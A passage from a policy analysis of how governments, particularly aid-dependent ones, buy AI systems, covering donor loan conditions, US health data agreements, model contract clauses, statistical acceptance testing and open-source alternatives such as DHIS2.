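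These results suggest that a lender could get most governments to publish their AI contracts. Publication would be useful even without further conditions, as the audit of Kenya's health platform showed. A promise to "audit the AI system" would be much easier to satisfy only on paper, since an audit of invoices would count. The lender would have to specify what the audit must report, such as the error rate on a random sample of decisions in each region.

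Promises are also harder to enforce after a loan has been paid out. Emergency loans are usually paid out all at once, so the IMF had little hold over a government that delayed keeping its promises. Its main remedy was to write the unkept promises into later loans, as it did for 19 countries. A lender financing an AI system over several years could hold back the payment for national rollout until the ministry had published the contract and the test results.

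### Where conditions lose their force

Donor conditions apply only to the money they come with. About 30 percent of World Bank lending goes straight into government budgets, as Dávid-Barrett and colleagues note, and the Bank's procurement rules do not cover it. Project loans leave a similar gap. Suppose a health ministry plans to spend $50 million on clinics and $50 million on a claims system, and a lender offers $50 million. If the ministry assigns the loan to the clinics, it can buy the claims system with its own money by direct award. The lender would see a clean tender for the clinics, even though its loan made the other purchase possible.

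A government can also go to a lender with looser rules, or accept a tied loan that fixes the supplier in advance. The studies of the 2003 reform would miss this because they cover only projects financed by the World Bank. If strict rules drove the most corrupt projects elsewhere, the Bank's contracts would look cleaner while the country's purchasing as a whole stayed as corrupt as before.

Donors also tend to check how a ministry buys more closely than what it gets. The Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had an agent review Kenya's medicine tenders before the awards. An audit by the Global Fund (2022) found that the medicines were of assured quality and competitively priced. But they took an average of 345 days to arrive after the ministry started a purchase, and the auditors found shortages at almost all the health facilities they visited. The safeguards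 focused on transparency, price and compliance, with too little monitoring of whether the goods arrived on time.

Kenny (2017), in *Anti-corruption policies are hurting the world's poorest*, argues that this is a general fault. By his account, the World Bank spends considerably more on procurement specialists, financial specialists and fraud investigators than on evaluating whether its projects improve people's lives. He wants donors to check that roads exist or that children are vaccinated, and to worry less about receipts.

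His proposal suits AI in one respect, because clean paperwork does not show that a model is accurate. But it relies on results that a donor can observe. An inspector can count vaccinated children, but checking a welfare formula requires a household survey, and results-based lending would have to include the cost of that survey. Process checks would also still be necessary, because a system that passes its test can still come with a contract that gives the supplier all the data.

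Donors have sometimes backed the tools that need testing, as the World Bank did with Jordan's Takaful program and the US aid agency USAID did with Kenya's means test. An agency that has recommended a method for years has a reason to judge it favorably. It can still pay for the test, but the country's audit office or a university should choose the testers and publish the findings.

### After the aid cuts

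In early 2025 the United States eliminated USAID, and later that year it began negotiating new health agreements directly with governments. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, puts the total at more than 30 countries and $20 billion by July 2026. China competes with the United States for influence in Africa, so the article's emphasis on resistance calls for some caution, but other outlets confirm that some African governments objected to the terms.

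Many of the objections concern data. The agreement offered to Ghana would have run for five years but required 25 years of citizens' health records, according to You and colleagues. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, said ten US entities would have had access without Ghana's approval each time. The access would have extended to dashboards, reporting tools and data models. He called this "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". In April 2026, Ghana refused to sign.

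Kenya did sign an agreement with the United States in December 2025. The United States pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya roughly $850 million. The American share is $320 million a year, about two-fifths of the annual budget of the department that bought the health platform. The payments depended on Kenya sending health data abroad, according to the magazine African Business, which You and colleagues cite. The High Court suspended the agreement, the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026, and a final ruling was due at the end of October.

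Zambia shelved its agreement in May 2026 after Washington wanted it signed together with a pact on critical minerals. It then negotiated a $3.6 billion version without the clauses on patient data and specimens (ABC News, *Zambia will sign $3.6 billion health plan with US*, 2026), which was signed on 8 October (allAfrica, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*, 2026). Even a government that depends on aid can sometimes remove a condition, though Zambia's minerals may have given it bargaining power that other countries lack.

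A donor that cuts its aid can demand less, because the government loses less by refusing. But when other donors leave, those that remain are harder to refuse. allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), a press release from campaigners, raises the concern that the United States is using health aid to extract terms on natural resources and sensitive data. If that is right, the United States is pursuing those terms with leverage it could have used to get a better tender.

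The change could also affect which systems ministries buy. A ministry that must connect its records to a foreign partner's reporting tools has a reason to choose software that already works with them, and this requirement can narrow a tender as much as a corrupt specification can. A donor that wants data quickly may also prefer a direct award. These are risks rather than findings, because the disputes reported so far concern the terms of the agreements, not the software contracts that may follow.

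A health ministry can limit the damage by keeping its data-sharing agreements separate from its choice of supplier. It could agree to send a partner specified statistics in an open format that any supplier's system can produce, and refuse any clause that names a product or gives a partner direct access to the database. The World Bank's procurement rules still apply to projects it finances, so a ministry could also buy its health information system with a Bank loan and put the contract through prior review. That would be slower, and it would help only if the reviewers included someone who could recognize a rigged technical requirement.

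## Contract terms written for AI, and buyers' experience of them

A lender has the most influence before a ministry signs a contract. After that, the ministry can hold its supplier only to the contract's terms, and an ordinary software contract may set no error limit and give no right to see the system's logs. Several public bodies and non-profits have therefore drafted terms for AI. The most useful to compare are a tender template from Chile, a contract schedule from the EU and a guide for purchasing staff.

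### Three documents, none of them binding today

ChileCompra, Chile's public purchasing agency, issued standard tender terms for AI and data science projects in December 2022. It wrote them with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university, and they covered services such as fraud detection and user profiling, according to the OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*. Public bodies had to use the terms for about a year. ChileCompra then withdrew them along with its other templates because a new procurement law required changes, Kaye (2024) reports in *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples*. The recommendations that replaced them are not binding, including the latest version, from March 2026, according to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*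 (2026).

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body can attach to its main contract. "High-risk" is a category in the EU's AI Act that includes systems for deciding who gets welfare benefits. The Commission calls the clauses a working document, and buyers do not have to use them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells described the 2025 update as "really minor" and found that the official commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice, which is the help a ministry without a procurement lawyer would need most.

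The third document, the *Buying AI* guide, offers advice but no legal text of its own. It is based on conversations and group sessions with more than fifty officials and experts, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Why we wrote this guidance*. Some of the advice is aimed at US state governments, such as the purchasing routes suggested in the Partnership's two-page summary, *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026).

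### Which failure each clause answers

| Clause | Where it appears | Failure it answers | What the buyer needs to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ownership | EU clauses, guide | Supplier keeps or reuses citizens' records | A lawyer who reads the annexes |
| Ownership of model and code | Guide, for custom code | State pays for software it cannot keep | A lawyer, and engineers who can run the code |
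| Export on exit | EU clauses, guide | Lock-in at renewal | A database administrator who tries an export every year |
| Audit access | EU clauses, guide, Chile's 2026 directive | Auditors cannot reach the logs | An auditor and a statistician |
| Testing | All three | System fails on local data | Survey staff and a statistician |
| Publication | EU clauses, partly optional | Secrecy hides a bad result | An official willing to publish |
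| Staged payment | Guide | State pays ahead of delivery | Delivery records, and a treasury that will refuse an invoice |
| Right to stop | EU clauses for the system, guide for the contract | Harm continues while the parties argue | Staff who can do the work by hand meanwhile |

The EU clauses give the public buyer strong rights over data. The buyer owns the records it supplies, including cleaned and labelled versions, and the supplier must return them in a common file format that the buyer chooses. But exceptions go in an annex that starts as a blank table, so an official who favors the supplier could add one line letting it train its other products on citizens' records. The clauses define "data sets" as data used to develop the system, which may leave out the scores and decisions it produces after launch. The supplier must hand over the logs it holds when the contract ends, but a careful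 ministry would still list its operating records by name.

Ownership of the model is harder to settle, and the EU clauses leave it open. The Open Contracting Partnership wants the state to own all custom code, but that would not have given Kenya the health platform's core software if the consortium had written it for sale elsewhere. A state could more realistically demand to keep whatever the supplier fitted to the state's own records. The Partnership's *Key questions to ask* suggests asking whether the buyer can export its models as well as its data.

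The EU clauses let the public body audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial change. The supplier must open its premises, make staff available for interviews and fix any defects by a set date, or it is in default. The public body may publish the audit's conclusions. A similar clause would have made it harder for the police in Mauritius to cite confidentiality to withhold the camera leases.

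These rights belong to the buyer, but a ministry that signed a bad contract has little reason to order an audit of it. A weak state should therefore name its supreme audit institution in the clause and make live access to the logs compulsory. Such access is optional in the EU clauses, and Kenya's auditors did not have it at the old insurer. The buyer must pay the auditor, and must also cover the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach, so it needs to budget for audits.

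Under the testing clause, the supplier tests the system against thresholds the parties set beforehand, and has to test in the buyer's own environment only if the buyer asks. "Delivery" occurs when the supplier announces that the system meets the agreed conditions. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Inside the EU, regulators enforcing the AI Act can challenge that judgment, but a ministry in Ghana or Jordan would have only its contract, to which it would have to add its own acceptance test.

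The EU clauses have no payment schedule. Under the guide's approach, a ministry might pay 20 percent on signing, 30 percent when the system passes the acceptance test, and the rest over three years of retests. A supplier that failed the first test would have received 20 percent of the price, whereas Ghana's health minister says Lightwave received 77 percent for less than half of the connections. Staged payment requires suppliers to trust the government to pay once they pass. If a ministry has a record of late payment, as Kenya's health ministry does, staged payment may drive bidders away or raise their prices. The ministry could reassure suppliers by putting the money in escrow and letting an independent tester release it.

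A right to stop can mean halting the system or ending the contract. The EU clauses require a stop button or similar procedure so that staff can halt the system, and they let staff overrule any single result, but the clauses give no right to end the contract early. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a short first term and a clause that allows termination with 60 to 90 days' notice. That notice period is reasonable for a chatbot but far too short for a national payments system. South Africa's welfare agency thought it would need at least 24 months to get a new system running. Only the buyer should have the right to terminate this way, because a supplier could use it to threaten to leave before the state had a replacement.

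A short first term can also deter bidders who need time to recover their equipment costs, as in South Africa. A ministry could pay separately for equipment and data conversion, and limit the short term to the running service.

All this assumes that the supplier will negotiate. For an off-the-shelf product, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the vendor's standard license with the buyer's requirements to find gaps. It warns that unrealistic demands on accuracy or transparency can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. The EU clauses on data governance assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the training data, which a local reseller of a foreign company's model probably cannot promise.

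Small buyers can share some of the work of writing contract terms. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in 2023, gives US public agencies shared AI contract templates, according to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. A regional group of ministries could do the same, and would have more bargaining power if all its members refused to sign contracts without the same few clauses.

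### An acceptance test with numbers

Suppose a vendor claims that its welfare system correctly classifies 95 percent of households as eligible or ineligible. The ministry picks 400 local households at random and sends surveyors to determine whether each is eligible. The system gets 360 right, or 90 percent. The vendor replies that 400 is a small sample and that the ministry was unlucky.

If the claim were true, results from samples of 400 would vary around 95 percent with a standard error of

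√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

A system that was really 95 percent accurate would fall at least 5 points short in about 3 samples out of 100,000, so chance does not explain the gap. The system's true accuracy on local households is probably between 87 and 93 percent.

The vendor would have a stronger case if it disputed the survey's accuracy. If the surveyors misjudged 3 percent of households at random, a system that is 95 percent accurate would score only about 92 percent, and chance could explain much of the remaining gap. The ministry should therefore send a second team to recheck every household where the system and the surveyors disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree.

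The contract also needs a pass mark below 95 percent, because a vendor whose system really is 95 percent accurate would otherwise fail about half the time. With a pass mark of 373 correct out of 400, that system would fail about 1 time in 20, and a 90 percent accurate system would pass less than 2 times in 100. A 92 percent accurate system would pass about 1 time in 5, but about half the time if the vendor could try three times. The contract should limit the number of retests and require new households for each one.

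The choice of performance measure matters as much as the pass mark. If 5 percent of insurance claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags anything is right 95 percent of the time. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to look at precision and recall as well as accuracy. For a fraud detector, precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent claims that are flagged. Flagging more claims usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the ministry has to decide how many honest clinics it is willing to investigate for each fraud it catches, which requires no engineering skill.

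### Sampling for the poorest

The 90 percent result could hide a serious failure. A random sample of 400 households would include about 40 from the poorest tenth of the population. If the system classified 29 of those 40 correctly and 331 of the other 360, it would score 90 percent overall, but only about 73 percent for the poorest households compared with 92 percent for the rest. For a family in the poorest tenth, an error almost always means losing help it should have received.

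Forty households are too few to prove this to a vendor. The ministry can instead interview equal numbers from both groups:

| How the ministry draws 400 households | From the poorest tenth | Margin of error, poorest tenth | Margin of error, all households |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 40 | ±14 points | ±3 points |
| Half from the poorest tenth | 200 | ±6 points | ±3.5 points |

The second design costs about the same and loses little precision overall. The ministry must then weight the results, because poor households make up half of the sample but a tenth of the population. If the system got 145 of the 200 poor households right and 184 of the 200 others, the raw score would be 82 percent. The weighted score would be 0.1 × 72.5 + 0.9 × 92, or 90 percent, so a vendor could fairly object to the raw score.

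Ministries need the system because they have no list of their poorest households. To find these households, surveyors can start with the poorest districts in the last census and ask a few screening questions about meals and work. They should include families that the program refused and families that never applied, because a sample of current recipients would miss everyone the system wrongly rejected. The EU clauses require documentation of accuracy for specific groups but leave the required accuracy levels blank, so a buyer can use the survey results to write in a separate minimum for the poorest.

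Another risk is that bias checks miss wrongful refusals. Kaye reports that SUSESO, the Chilean agency that hears appeals over medical leave, assessed its models with measures that include the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio. Both compare how often two groups get a favorable result. If the agency approved 60 percent of claims from one group and 48 percent from another, the difference would be 12 points and the ratio 0.8. Neither measure shows which decisions were right. If poorer workers had stronger claims on average, equal approval rates could mean that the agency was wrongly refusing more of their claims.

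### What buyers report

There is little published evidence from officials who buy AI, and little of it comes from poor countries. The largest group is the fifty or more people behind the *Buying AI* guide, who wanted plain-language explanations of what to look for, better cooperation between purchasing and technical teams, and help preparing their organizations to use AI. Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* reports that many public bodies were buying tools without the in-house capacity to integrate them or challenge vendors' claims. StateScoop, a US news site on government technology, reports that an earlier survey by the organization found strong demand for training and more capacity to buy AI.

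These findings fit the argument that weak buyers cannot judge quality, but they do not show how common the problem is. The Open Contracting Partnership's account of the research does not break the findings down by country. People who volunteer for a session on buying AI are probably more interested in the subject than the average purchasing officer. The organization also advises governments on procurement, so it has some reason to emphasize the need for advice.

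The evidence from Chile is more detailed but comes from fewer people. ChileCompra's work with the university took two years and included two trial purchases, one of them a model to help the National Health Fund prevent fraud. Romina Garrido, who coordinated the project, said one of the biggest challenges was that the market was unprepared. Many potential vendors, even large ones, did not know the ethical requirements, and her team had to write guides for them, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025). A country with fewer suppliers should expect the same difficulty, and strict terms could leave it with a single bidder.

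Rodrigo Moya manages technology projects at SUSESO, where about 80 people handled some 200,000 claims in a year. Under the compulsory terms, his agency hired one firm to build a model for medical leave claims and another to audit an existing model for mental health claims. Moya told Kaye that the template was "rigid" and gave too much weight to price and competition. He would have preferred more weight on bidders' experience with data protection and bias. That change would also have given officials more discretion, and studies of open tendering suggest that discretion is most harmful where the state is weak.

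Moya still thought the terms had succeeded in making suppliers analyze their systems' impact and document the results. The terms also led the agency's finance staff to take the criteria more seriously, and helped him make time for ethical questions that he would otherwise have skipped to meet deadlines. But the terms gave staff no guidance on how to combine a model's prediction with their own judgment, and he worried that a good score on a fairness test would become an argument for removing people from the decision.

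Staff from the university's public innovation lab joined the weekly progress meetings and helped his agency with the evaluations. A ministry that copied Chile's terms without such a partner would receive the same documents but might have nobody to read them.

Chile is a high-income country, so the problem is probably easier there than in poorer countries. In July 2026 Colombia, a middle-income country, published a study of its public AI contracts from 2020 to 2025. The study, Colombia Compra Eficiente's *Diagnostico sobre la Contratacion Publica de Soluciones Tecnologicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), charts the contracts' average value and distribution across departments. Researchers could use contract data like these to choose a random sample of buyers and ask what they signed, whether they had ever tested the system and whether they had ever withheld a payment. There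 seems to be no such survey for any low-income country.

### Has any clause changed an outcome?

No published evidence seems to show that an AI clause lowered a system's error rate, cut a renewal price or helped a government leave its supplier. Moya's account comes closest, but it is about paperwork and attention. Four months after Chile's 2026 directive was published, the OECD described its results as primarily expected rather than observed.

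Success stories do not establish that paying for outcomes works. Procurement Magazine presents a US health agency's contract as proof because one of the tools saves about $3 million a month. The saving may be real, but the tool might have saved as much under an ordinary contract.

Chile's template was compulsory for about a year, so researchers could use the country's records to compare the number of bidders, the prices and whether anyone tested the system for bias in AI purchases before, during and after that period. They would also have to count direct awards, because a demanding template could have led officers to avoid open tenders, as the comptroller's audits had done. The 2026 directive covers every method of purchase, so following it would remove that incentive, but officers are free to ignore it.

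The clauses are worth including despite the lack of evidence. A right to export data, for example, takes little work to write and is hard to add later. But because evidence is lacking, a ministry has reason to put its scarce staff time into the few clauses it can enforce. A ministry with one lawyer and one statistician could manage data return, a local acceptance test and payment that depends on passing the test.

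### Building it, or sharing it

A government can avoid some of these clauses by owning the software from the start. DHIS2, the best-known example in health, is free, open-source software that ministries in more than 70 countries use to collect figures from clinics, such as malaria cases and vaccinations. It grew out of work in South Africa in the 1990s, and a center at the University of Oslo coordinates its development. Kenya has run its national health reporting on it for more than a decade.

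Any ministry may copy and change the code, so no supplier can withhold it. Several firms can compete to host or adapt the system, and a ministry can learn from neighbors who use the same product. Partner groups in Africa and Asia train local staff. These benefits address lock-in because a ministry can change its support contractor without changing the software.

DHIS2's license is free, but a ministry must still pay for servers, security, training and administrators, whom private employers may hire away. If a contractor customizes the software too heavily, the ministry can no longer install the shared updates and is locked in to that contractor despite the free license. Donors have also paid for much of the core development, so the countries that use DHIS2 share a risk when aid falls.

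In the earlier example of a locked-in claims system, cheaper switching saved the state $20 million over ten years after a direct award, but nothing after a fully competitive tender. If open-source software made switching that much cheaper, the state could spend up to $2 million a year on an in-house team after a direct award before using up the saving. After a competitive tender, a ministry would have to justify the team by better control of the system or more local skill.

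DHIS2 mainly collects and displays data, so its record is weak evidence of whether a shared fraud model would be accurate. Shared code can solve the problems of ownership and export, but each country would still need its own acceptance test. Publishing a fraud detector in full could also help dishonest clinics avoid it. A group of ministries could share the software and keep each country's fitted model private except to auditors.

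In-house development makes the most sense for simple models such as Kenya's income formula, which a national statistics office could fit and test without a vendor. A claims engine that must process thousands of payments a day is a much larger job, and a failed public attempt to build one could cost more than an expensive contract.

Procurement capture remains possible when a ministry builds its own AI system, because its team still buys servers and hires contractors. The tender-rigging allegations in Albania concern the agency that built the Diella chatbot in-house. The ministry also has no supplier to sue if the system fails, so an outside body would have to run the acceptance test and publish the result.
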